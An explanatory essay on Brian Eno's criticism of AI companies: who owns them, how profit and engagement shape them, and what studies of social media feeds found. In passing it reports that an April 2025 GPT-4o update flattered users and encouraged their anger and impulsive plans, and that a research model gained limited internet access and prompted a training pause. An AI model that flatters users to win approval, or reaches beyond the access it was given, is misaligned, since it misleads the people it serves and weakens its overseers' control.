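# Brian Eno on AI companies, profit and the concentration of technological power

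## Who Brian Eno is and what he has said about AI companies

Brian Eno, born in 1948, is an English musician, record producer and visual artist, best known for pioneering ambient music, quiet music meant to set the mood of a room as much as to hold a listener's attention. He has built systems that generate music since the 1970s, and since late 2024 he has publicly criticised companies that develop artificial intelligence. His main point is that he worries less about the technology than about who owns it and what they want to do with it. He wrote this in "AI's Walking Dog", a short essay published in December 2024 in the *Boston Review* forum *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov and Eno, 2024), and has returned to it in interviews since.

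Eno ranks ownership first among his concerns about AI. The same essay also counts AI among the technologies that make it easier for people to live cut off from one another, which a change of owner would not obviously fix. He makes two complaints about ownership, that a small number of people control the technology and that they run their companies for profit, and one could accept either and reject the other.

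Eno mostly uses "AI" to mean generative AI, software trained on large collections of human work that produces new text, images or sound on request. His argument also relies on two business terms, venture capital and engagement. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, in the hope of a very large return. Most of these companies disappoint, so investors depend on the few that grow enormously, and founders who take the money also accept that expectation. Eno opens his essay with Thoreau's advice to beware of enterprises that require new clothes, and suggests that today the warning should be about venture capital. Engagement is the time and activity that users give a service, measured in clicks, replies, minutes or messages. Eno reads "maximize engagement" as code for "maximize profits", and his main evidence about where AI is heading is what the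 pursuit of engagement did to social media.

### Music from a system

Eno became known in the early 1970s as the synthesizer player in the band Roxy Music. He went on to work on records by David Bowie, Talking Heads, U2, Laurie Anderson and Coldplay, and he composed the Windows 95 startup sound, as Klein reminds listeners in *A Breath of Fresh Air With Brian Eno*. His work that bears on AI is less famous and more technical.

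One piece on Eno's 1978 album *Music for Airports* consists of single sung notes, each on its own loop of tape. He later gave rough lengths for three of the loops: 23½ seconds, 25⅞ seconds and 29 15/16 seconds. Each note repeats at its own fixed interval, and because the intervals do not divide evenly into one another, the notes keep falling into new combinations. Eno chose the notes and cut the tape but did not compose these combinations. At exactly the lengths he gave, the three loops would take about 27 days to return to their starting alignment.

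In the 1990s he named this way of working "generative music". The composer sets up a system of rules and materials that produces different music each time. (The 1978 record is only a fixed extract from what its loops could produce, a limit that software later removed.) His example is a set of wind chimes. The maker chooses how many tubes to hang and which notes they sound, which sets the range of what can happen and rules out wrong notes. The order and timing depend on the wind, so nobody can predict what the next minute will sound like.

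Klein describes these systems as a forerunner of much of today's AI, and they are similar in that a person starts a process and gets back something he did not write. But Eno sees differences. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. In the *Boston Review*, Eno asks why a system that takes "the next most probable step" would produce anything surprising. He also objects that we have no idea where AI's text comes from, and he suspects that its sources are narrower than they look, consisting of printed books by a small sliver of the English-speaking world.

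Eno's point about probability is weaker than he suggests. He recalls with some pleasure his own earlier experiments with Markov chain generators, which also work by probable next steps, choosing each note or word according to the odds of its following the one before. Language models don't always take the most likely step either. They usually draw at random from among the likely ones, and developers can turn the randomness up or down. He also misdescribes the training material, which includes web pages, forums and computer code as well as books, and is in many languages, though mostly English. His systems do still differ from language models in who chooses the material. The composer chooses a handful of notes and knows every one of them, whereas a language model's training material is chosen by a company, is too large for anyone to read through, and is never seen by the user.

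### The artistic complaint

Eno also finds much of what AI makes dull. He compares it to Samuel Johnson's dog walking on its hind legs, which does it badly but impresses us by doing it at all. The effect wears off, he says, and what was awesome becomes funny, then slightly ridiculous, then grotesque. He has also used "munge", his word for muddy paint water, to describe how everything blends into one indistinct colour. He has tried several songwriting and picture-making programs and says they left him intrigued and bored at once, rather as if he had eaten a lot of sweets when he was hungry. In his experience, the output slides towards greeting-card verse unless the user explicitly forbids it ("Don't rhyme moon with June!") and then throws most of the results away. The larger problem is that the user has skipped the making. Eno told Klein that children learn through play and adults play through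 art, and on that view a person who orders a finished song has missed what the song was for. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, borrows Eno's vocabulary in *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* to explain why he finds the output of large models blander than human art. Eno does think that AI could help an artist a good deal by pointing out patterns in work in progress, or by nudging the artist into territory that is unfamiliar "and yet interestingly connected".

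This criticism of AI music doesn't depend on who owns the companies, since a cooperative's model could rhyme "moon" with "June" just as often, and a monopolist could train one that wrote wonderful songs. A reader who enjoys AI music can therefore reject the comparison to a walking dog without having answered the argument about ownership.

### The statements in order

Eno's case against AI companies is scattered across one essay of a little over a thousand words and interviews in which he also talked about albums and books. Even his proposal that the companies return half their profits to society is closer to a remark than a plan.

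The essay came first, on 4 December 2024, as a reply to Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, who had asked what AI might have become if the Cold War had not shaped it. Eno agreed with him that AI has not served the public good as it could have, and that the setting in which it developed explains why. Of the people he objects to, he names only the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Eno calls Andreessen's visions of the future "wildly hubristic" and faults him for dismissing possible harms as "safety-ism". He adds that he would have liked a few more "safety-ists" around when engineers were writing the algorithms for social media. Elsewhere he has been ruder, speaking of "mad billionaires".

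In 2025 Eno spoke to Zane Lowe, a presenter at Apple Music, about a new ambient album, *Aurum*. Simpson reported the conversation in an article for the website MusicRadar, *In terms of what it's done to societies, it's been a catastrophe*. Eno said the biggest problem with AI is "not intrinsic to AI" but that the technology is "owned by the same few people". He said he has less and less interest in their thinking and more and more criticisms of their effect on the world. Here he emphasized how few owners there are, while the essay had focused more on their aims. He also said social media had been a catastrophe for societies and mildly useful at the same time.

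Eno also told Lowe that he enjoys how people keep finding uses for music technology that its designers never thought of. This cuts against his own argument. If it holds for AI as well, the owners' intentions should matter less than he fears, because users will adapt the tools to their own purposes. The obvious answer, which Eno did not give but his position needs in some form, is that a musician who buys a synthesizer can take it home and misuse it in private, whereas most people reach generative AI through a service on a company's computers, which the company can watch, alter or withdraw.

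The setting is also awkward. Apple, one of the largest technology companies in the world, conducted the interview, and *Aurum* was released only on its streaming service. This does not make Eno's complaint false, but it shows that he is willing to do business with some of the owners of technology he criticizes.

In another conversation from 2025, after the US launch of his book *What Art Does*, Eno spoke with the American writer Baratunde Thurston on Life With Machines. The description of the episode, *Is AI the Death of Creativity*, lists among its subjects why Eno does not trust the people controlling AI, the mediocrity of machine-made art and the myth of the self-made genius. Eno has long discussed the last of these, and prefers to speak of "scenius", the creative intelligence of a whole scene rather than of a lone genius. The programme's AI co-producer, BLAIR, contributed its own imitations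 of Oblique Strategies, the cards with cryptic instructions that Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt devised in the 1970s for artists who were stuck.

Eno then appeared on the *Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, on 3 October 2025. Much of the conversation is about art and feeling, but one passage helps explain why engagement bothers him so much. Eno told Klein that advertisers, politicians and anyone else with something to sell tell people what they ought to like "probably about 10,000 or 12,000 times a day", which makes it easy for people to forget what they do like. He called persuasion the biggest industry in the Western world. The figures are a guess and he was not talking about AI at that point, but someone who thinks this way has a reason to distrust any machine that makes money by holding people's attention, however well it writes.

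### The 2026 interview

Sian Watson of the Associated Press interviewed Eno in his home studio in London in the autumn of 2026, and the agency published the interview on the night of 12 October. The American radio station WGAU carried it as *Brian Eno on relaunching Opal Records, 'Music for Airports,' AI and Palestine* (2026). The occasion was the return of Opal, a record label dormant since 1991. Eno was thinking of putting out twelve albums of unreleased music on it, and was pleased that he "wouldn't have to twist anybody's arm".

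Eno said the possibility of working with AI fascinates him, but he objects to its ownership and to "the moral and social values of the people who own it", whom he called some of the worst people to be in charge of something so powerful. His second problem is that the companies are all chasing money, so they try to outdo each other at making it, without regard for benefit to the world. He said the time when a technology is emerging is very important and the public needs to be engaged in it somehow. Otherwise, he said, we end up with the present "ludicrous situation" of agentic AIs that are too powerful for any of us to understand. Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, using other programs, whereas a chatbot only answers. *Brian Eno prepara 12 album di inediti e bacchetta Ed Sheeran* (2026), in the Italian music magazine OndaRock, summarizes the end of his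 answer as the view that the spread of such systems results from a serious failure of regulation.

He had said most of this before. In his 2024 essay he also put ownership first, and he was already complaining of companies that rush products to market and cut corners on the social effects. But he has become harsher about the owners themselves, and by 2026 he was judging their character, where in 2024 he had objected mainly to what they wanted to do. He names nobody in the WGAU text and offers no evidence for that judgement, so it is the hardest part of his case to test. It may also be the part he needs least, because if profit and rivalry push companies in the way he describes, they would push decent owners too.

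The remark about agentic AI is newer, and it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the technology is not the main problem. A system that nobody understands would be a worry even if a university or a health ministry ran it. Eno would presumably reply that we have such systems because the companies raced and the regulators let them, so the owners are to blame for this worry too. That plausibly explains how quickly the systems arrived. It is a less plausible explanation of why they are hard to understand, because academic researchers struggle to explain how quite small neural networks work, even when nobody built them for profit.

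In 2025 Eno objected that the same few people own AI, and in 2026 that they compete with each other too earnestly. Both can be true of a handful of rivals. More companies in the field would reduce the control those few people have, but might well intensify the competition.

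## How the profit motive is said to shape AI

Eno's complaint about profit rests on a prediction. A company run primarily for profit, he writes in Morozov and Eno, will produce "entirely different outcomes" from one run for the public good, and he has no patience with people who trust the market's "invisible hand" to close the gap. He never sets out the reasoning in one place. Put together from the essay and the Klein interview, it runs roughly like this:

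1. A company run for profit gives its staff and software a number to raise. On social media the number was engagement.
2. Anger holds people's attention, so software that raises engagement spreads angry posts.
3. People who spend their days among angry posts become more hostile themselves.
4. Public life suffers, so badly that Eno traces "the collapse of democracy in most of our countries" to social media.
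5. Companies with the same motive are now building AI, so AI will go the same way.

Eno doesn't accuse anyone of planning this. He told Klein that social media grew out of a misunderstanding. Its makers, he said, wanted to create an amazing medium in which everyone could communicate and also to make a lot of money from it. He calls the results "unpredicted". In the essay, he describes the experience as a "bad omen" for AI, which is weaker than a forecast, but he adds that the same thing is already happening.

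The first step in Eno's argument is less specific to profit than he makes it sound. Most large organizations end up chasing numbers, and even the BBC, which has no shareholders, counts its viewers. But profit adds a reason never to be satisfied with the number, and Eno's joke about venture capital is about that pressure. The joke adapts Thoreau's warning in *Walden* against enterprises that require new clothes "and not rather a new wearer of clothes". Thoreau was mocking people who change their outfit when they ought to change themselves, while Eno's version is more about obligation. A firm that lives on its own earnings can decide that it is big enough, or that its users already spend enough time with it, but a firm that has taken venture capital can't easily decide either because it owes its investors growth. The joke does identify the companies that will find it hardest to turn down money,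 but it fails as a rule for telling good companies from bad ones. Moderna, which made one of the first Covid vaccines, also began with venture capital.

### What the feed experiments found

The step from engagement to anger has good support. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's ranking software chose for 806 American users with those they would have seen without it (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The software ranked tweets by how likely it predicted a user was to share them, reply to them or linger over them, among other signals. For each user, the researchers mixed the ten tweets it ranked highest with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each one.

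The tweets the software chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also thought somewhat worse of the other side after reading the chosen tweets.

When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users rated the political tweets the software picked 0.18 of a standard deviation lower than the most recent political tweets. They rated the software's choices as a whole very slightly higher. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site when the software picks their tweets. A company that looked only at time spent on the site would have concluded that its users were happy, which is the kind of problem Eno has in mind.

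Another result fits Eno's argument less well, because users seem to want some of the hostility they see. Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets according to what each user said they wanted. Anger fell, and so did hostility between the camps, but the hostility fell mainly because users had filtered out the other side's tweets and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common as before.

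*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such posts change the people who read them. The experiment ran on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American election campaign. Volunteers installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight warning signs, including support for political violence and distrust of other people, and flagged any post that showed at least four. The extension left the feeds alone for three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some volunteers and added extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged. The final sample was 1,256 people.

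The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. These shifts are small on that scale, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each one equals at least three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, and each took a week. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

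The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that hostility is profitable. Volunteers spent about as long on X whether they saw more hostile posts or fewer, and the flagged posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones. If that holds generally, X could have shown users less hostility without losing much money, so the pursuit of profit doesn't explain very well why it didn't. But the study was too small to settle this. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared at a rate of 1.07 per cent, against 0.52 per cent in their control group. That difference could be chance, but if it were real, it would matter a great deal to a company.

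Earlier and better-known experiments had found no effect on attitudes at all. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the usual ranked feed to one that simply showed the newest posts first. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil material, though on both platforms they saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not move. Nor did attitudes move when the academics cut down reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, as an interview with Andy Guess, one of the academics, makes clear in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

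Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a partial explanation. They paid X users in the United States to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random, so some users had the ranking switched on and others had it switched off. 4,965 people finished. Switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 of a standard deviation and moved people's opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off had no comparable effect, probably because people start following activists whom the ranked feed shows them and keep following them after the ranking is gone. If so, the 2020 experiment was unlikely to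 detect the effect, because it only took the ranking away.

This supports Eno's argument, since it suggests that the null result from Meta's platforms is less reassuring than it looked. It also weakens it slightly, because the ranking had no measurable effect in either direction on how hostile people felt towards the other party. The harm Eno describes is anger, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found a change of opinion, which a conservative reader might not call a harm.

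These effects fall far short of a collapse of democracy. The experiments measured feelings and opinions over a few days or months in one country, and Americans' dislike of the opposing party was growing well before Facebook existed. Eno could fairly answer that such experiments are bound to miss a good deal. They change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's alone, but ranking by engagement may also have led users to write more of what it rewards, a possibility that Milli and colleagues raise. The true effect may well be larger. Still, Eno called the collapse "very traceable" to social media, and nobody has yet established that link. There is also a gap earlier in his argument. Every platform in these studies belonged to a company, so the studies compare ways of ordering posts but don't show how a network run for the public good would have ordered them.

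### From feeds to chatbots

The final step of the argument, from social media to AI, depends on how a chatbot makes money. Showing one more post costs a social network almost nothing, and the network may sell an advert beside it, whereas a chatbot has to compute every answer, which is expensive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends one cent on each message its chatbot answers. Alice pays a flat $20 a month and sends 300 messages, which cost the company $3, so it keeps $17. The company then makes the chatbot more flattering, and Alice sends 500. Her messages now cost $5, so the company keeps $15, which is $2 a month less than before. Bob uses a free version that shows an advert after every fifth message, and advertisers pay ten cents for each advert. The company therefore earns two cents a message and keeps one after costs. If flattery leads Bob to send 200 more messages,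 the company makes $2 more profit.

The loss on Alice resembles a real one. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected.

Eno has reason to worry about profit as well as advertising, because a subscriber like Alice can cancel. Suppose that nine in ten subscribers like her renew each month. They stay for ten months on average, and at $17 a month the company makes $170 from each. If the flattering version raises renewals to 92 per cent, they stay for twelve and a half months, and even at $15 a month the company makes $187.50. So a subscription business has no reason to want more messages for their own sake, but it has a reason to want customers who feel they can't do without the product. A young company living on venture capital may also not mind losing money on messages if its investors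 want to see a large number of users.

Flattery is also what annoys Eno most when he uses a chatbot. He told Klein that it "really drives me mad" and recommended the habit of his friend Danny Hillis, who begins by asking the chatbot not to flatter him. Eno didn't connect this with profit, although it would have supported his argument better than most of the examples he gives. Klein had tried keeping a diary in a chatbot, and at first he found its replies more insightful and supportive than what he got from people he knew. By about the tenth reply, he was tired of hearing the same praise. If most people react like Klein, flattery will attract customers at first but then drive them away, which would weaken the case that the profit motive encourages it.

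On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model praised people too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

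This closely resembles Eno's story about engagement. A company trained its software on a proxy for what people liked and got something that people, on reflection, did not want. The part about profit fits less well, because ChatGPT carried no advertising then and the ratings measured approval, not time spent. A charity that trained a model on the same ratings would probably have produced the same flattery. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, while social networks have kept ranking by engagement for years.

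Advertising has since arrived. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT for American users of its free plan and its cheapest paid one, and the test began in February. The company promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that adverts would not influence the answers, and it denied optimizing for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, declared in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that it would carry no adverts, partly because they would give it an incentive to pursue engagement. That is Eno's argument almost exactly, made by a company with a great deal of venture capital behind it. (It was also a cheaper promise for Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, than it would have been for OpenAI.)

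If OpenAI keeps its word, nobody will train the model to raise engagement, so the first step in the chain Eno describes won't happen. But the temptation is real, as Bob's extra $2 shows, and users can't check from their own conversations whether the company has kept its word. Outside researchers could do for ChatGPT roughly what Milli and colleagues did for Twitter, by comparing how the same model talks to people who see adverts and people who don't.

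### Speed and brakes

Eno's other worry about the profit motive is haste. He writes that the drive for market share makes a company release its product as fast as possible, even if it hasn't understood what the product will do to society. Social value and security are much lower priorities. He says that raising market share is "the same thing" as raising profit, which is wrong, because some AI companies lose money to win customers. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument about haste, though, because a company that only wanted profit might wait until its product was ready, whereas one that wants market share has to worry that a rival will get there first.

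Eno thinks the hurry removes friction, the resistance that slows the arrival of new things. He values friction because it gives people time to see what is happening and correct it. He told Klein that we seem to have invented a car that does 750 miles an hour and left out the brakes, "because brakes slow down the profits, basically".

Eno also disagrees with Marc Andreessen on this point. Eno wishes there had been more "safety-ists" in the early years of social media, when Andreessen joined Facebook's board (2008). He doesn't address the argument in Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that faster development would have prevented. That could well be true of medical tools, and the victims of delay are harder to count because nobody knows who they are. The argument is much weaker for social media feeds and chatbot companions, since a year's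 delay would have done most users very little harm. Eno replies to people who call such caution Luddite that the Luddites understood the effects of the new mill machinery better than the mill owners did. The Luddites did foresee what the machinery would do to their own trade, but it is less clear whether they foresaw the cheap clothing it would produce.

In the autumn of 2026, two of the leading companies slowed or paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Associated Press interview in which Eno complained that the companies only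 want to outdo each other appears to have taken place during this pause, on 29 September, judging by the photograph WGAU published with it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

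Companies racing for customers have sometimes been willing to slow down, so Eno's picture is too simple on that point. He has a better case that slowing down achieves little. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay in training, and *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled that delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Eno wanted friction so that the public could see what was coming and have some say in it, and three days is too short for much of either. Both companies also decided for themselves when to stop, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start again.

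## Why it matters to Eno that a few people own AI

Eno's complaint about ownership would apply even to an AI organization that didn't seek profit. Suppose a foundation with no shareholders ran the world's only good chatbot, and its five trustees wanted nothing for themselves. They would still have to decide which questions it answers and whose values it reflects, and anyone who disagreed with them would have no good alternative. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes a similar point about the state in the forum where Morozov and Eno appeared, writing that government control of AI may be no better than corporate control, given the governments the world has.

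Eno mostly asserts his complaint about who owns AI rather than arguing for it. He told Zane Lowe that AI is "owned by the same few people". When Klein asked whether generative music and generative AI were generative in the same sense, he said yes, but added that his own systems "are not owned by mad billionaires". He said the "single most important question" is who should control AI. He doesn't answer it, and the evidence he offers is what billionaires did with social media, which returns him to the subject of engagement. He also treats owning AI and controlling it as the same thing, and he neither offers nor claims to offer a theory of control.

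The word "same" suggests a reason. Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram as well as Meta's AI, Google owns YouTube and makes the Gemini models, and Elon Musk controls both X and the company behind the chatbot Grok. If Eno means that people who did harm with one technology shouldn't be in charge of the next, he has a case against these companies, but a weaker one against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had never run a social network when they built their first chatbots.

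Wendy Liu, a writer and former software engineer, offers a more general reason in the same forum. She writes that a sales bot pushes customers to spend more because the company wants the money and has built that aim into the bot, not because doing so is intelligent. She adds that someone cleaning data for an AI company for very low wages may have quite different values from a billionaire with a $177 million house. Her reason applies even if the owners are neither mad nor greedy, as long as they are few and live unlike most of the people who use what they make.

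### Who steered AI

Morozov supplies the history that Eno leaves out. His 2024 essay for Boston Review begins with the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw developed in 1957 with support from the RAND Corporation. RAND was a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The program compared the current situation with a goal and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. This worked best when the goal was clearly defined and the rules stayed fixed. Morozov thinks it is no coincidence that early AI solved problems the way clerks and administrators did at the institutions that paid for it.

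Morozov calls those institutions (corporations, government agencies and the military) the "Efficiency Lobby". They wanted smoother operations and tighter control, and researchers gave them a science that defined intelligence as reaching a goal. Nobody lobbied for computers that would help citizens explore different futures. Morozov's strongest evidence comes from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy later said, quite happily, that AI would have grown much more slowly in the United States if its founders had had to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and other scientists to fund it.

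Morozov also gives examples of computer projects with other purposes. In Argentina, the scientist Oscar Varsavsky wanted to model possible styles of national development, such as "hippie", "authoritarian" and "creative", so that citizens could see the costs of each and choose. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government began Project Cybersyn, a computer system meant to help workers manage the country's main industries. The coup of 1973 ended it before anyone could tell how well it worked. These projects show that people had other ideas for computers, though not that the ideas would have succeeded.

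Eno agrees with Morozov's diagnosis but doesn't take up his remedy, a political project to develop both technology and society along noncapitalist lines. The two men are closer in how they like to work. Morozov borrows an image from the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm of a Stone Age man who strolls along with no plan, notices a stone, and only then thinks of making a spear. Eno has a similar taste for unintended uses. Morozov cites him as an example because he once urinated into Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as art, to make it subversive again.

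Morozov found some of this freedom in AI. He can't write code, but in less than an afternoon he built a language-learning app by linking three paid AI services, one of which costs $99 a month, with ChatGPT writing the program. OpenAI charges him even when its model tells him that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, so it has little reason to help users share answers that somebody has already paid for. Morozov compares this to a private owner charging admission to Storm's field of stones. The owner sets the price and can close the field, however inventive the visitors are.

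Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, thinks Morozov has the history partly backwards. In the 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, spent military money on some of the first computer science departments and on Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which built tools to extend human thinking. He also laid the foundations for the network that grew into the internet. He wanted computers to work with people rather than replace them. During the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military use, and ARPA narrowed its work to weapons. Licklider warned in 1979 that if the government abandoned networking, corporate monopolies would dominate it. In Tang's account, companies took over because the government withdrew public funding, and opponents of the military helped bring about that withdrawal.

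Morozov replied that one of Tang's present-day successes, India's public digital infrastructure, mainly serves Indian capitalists. He didn't answer the harder point about Licklider, whose example shows that a funder with narrow purposes can pay for something much broader. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, add that the Pentagon can't have shaped today's AI very much, since AI mostly didn't work while the Pentagon was paying for it. They blame venture capitalists and big technology companies instead. A funder's influence may depend on how closely it watches the work. Morozov quotes an AI researcher who wrote in 1997 that if the field was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". A company that has spent billions on computers and needs the money back is likely to be less indulgent.

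Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that the way companies now build AI favours the companies that own it. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at recognizing images, the field has relied on ever more data and computing power, which only a few companies have in quantity. But three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, and they trained it on two graphics cards made for gamers. Bigger systems caught on because they worked, and companies gained their advantage later, when building a system that worked well began to cost more than a university could pay.

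### The Luddites and the mill owners

Eno's remark that the Luddites understood the mills "more holistically" than the owners did is really about who gets to judge a technology. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, describes a debate between two of them that fits Eno's position closely. John Booth, an apprentice saddlemaker, argued that the machines would be an almost unmixed blessing "if society were differently constituted". George Mellor, a Luddite leader, interrupted him with "If, if, if!" and said the masters would never allow it. Merchant warns that the account is surely embellished. Eno is on Booth's side, since he too thinks that the trouble lies with the owners rather than the machine, and he has no better reply to Mellor than Booth had. (Booth ended up joining Mellor's men.)

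Mellor said in 1811 that the tendency of the machines was "all one way", towards more wealth and power for the owners. He was right about his own lifetime, but later generations of British workers earned much more. He was hanged in January 1813. The people a machine harms first can know things about it that its owners don't, which is one of the good reasons to give them a say.

Merchant's modern example shows that workers can get a say without owning anything. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won a three-year contract that let them decide how to use it in their writing. Eno tends to treat ownership and control as the same thing, which obscures this possibility. It is open mainly to people with a strong union, as Merchant admits, and most illustrators and copywriters are freelancers who don't have one.

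### How few people are in charge

The AI Now Institute argued in its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, that even successful AI start-ups depend on the largest technology firms for computing power and access to customers. Edward Ongweso Jr., a writer on technology and finance, writes in the *Boston Review* forum that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together put twice as much money into AI start-ups in 2023 as venture capitalists did. Eno's joke about venture capital therefore targeted the smaller investors.

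Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, shows that a few people can control a company even when it has many shareholders. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most of the board. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Keeping the pledge would therefore answer part of Eno's complaint about profit, but not his complaint about ownership.

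The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board. This is a real check, because a board can normally dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have no shares of their own to protect. The founders' special vote also lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. Two small groups, neither chosen by the public, therefore share control of Anthropic that one group might have held alone.

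Competition limits all of these people to some extent. Klein told Eno that the leading companies are mostly about even, which he attributed to their training on the same material. A user who dislikes one company's decisions can usually try another's model, which users of the imaginary foundation could not do. But switching doesn't help when all the companies want the same thing.

### What a downloadable model changes

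The best evidence against Eno's claim that a "few people" own AI comes from China. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone with the necessary hardware can download and run. According to a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees (summarized in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026), American start-ups and large companies have widely adopted these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen consider this a security risk and say that removing the models later would take years.

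A company that downloads a model has more control over it than a subscriber to ChatGPT does. The developer can't raise the price of the copy, read what users type into it or withdraw it, and the company can retrain it for purposes the developer never thought of. Having a copy is much closer to Eno's relationship with a synthesizer than subscribing is.

But somebody still has to run a downloaded model, and the largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and a good laptop has perhaps 32. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent computers, often from the same large firms that AI Now worries about. Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone a say in the next one. Schneier and Sanders make this point about Meta's Llama models, whose training data Meta kept secret, and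 contrast them with BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration built in 2022 with freely licensed data and public computers.

Eno told Klein a story that suggests another limit. He once urged Yamaha to make its DX7 synthesizer easier to program, and the company said there was no point, because every DX7 that came in for repair still had only its original presets. Most users of open-weight models will probably keep the original settings too, which leaves a good deal of influence with whoever chose them. Software has one advantage, because one person who retrains a model can share the result with everybody.

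Spreading AI more widely would also worsen another problem that worries Eno. Anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. If he is right that AI agents are already too powerful to understand, he can't simply want more people to have them.

### Microsoft and Apple

Eno has done business with large technology companies for three decades. He told the San Francisco Chronicle in 1996 that Microsoft's commission for the Windows 95 startup sound arrived when he was "completely bereft of ideas", and that he was glad to have a specific problem to solve (quoted in Coding Horror's *The Windows 95 Startup Sound*). The brief asked for music that was inspiring, universal, optimistic, futuristic, sentimental and emotional, among other things. One of Eno's most widely heard works thus began with a corporation's list of goals,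 although Morozov complains that goals fixed in advance narrow the imagination. Stereogum notes that the sound entered the Library of Congress's National Recording Registry in 2025.

That May, Eno asked Microsoft, his former client, to suspend all services supporting operations that "contribute to violations of international law". He made the request in "Not in My Name", an open letter that Hot Press dates to 20 May. Microsoft had just confirmed that it supplied technology to Israel's Ministry of Defence, but said it had found no evidence of anyone using its products to harm people in Gaza. Eno promised to give his Windows 95 fee to Palestinian aid (Ross, 2025, *Brian Eno to donate fee from Windows ‘95 chime to Palestine aid*). He also sided with Microsoft employees protesting against the contracts (PC Gamer, *Brian Eno, creator of the Windows 95 startup sound, calls on Microsoft*).

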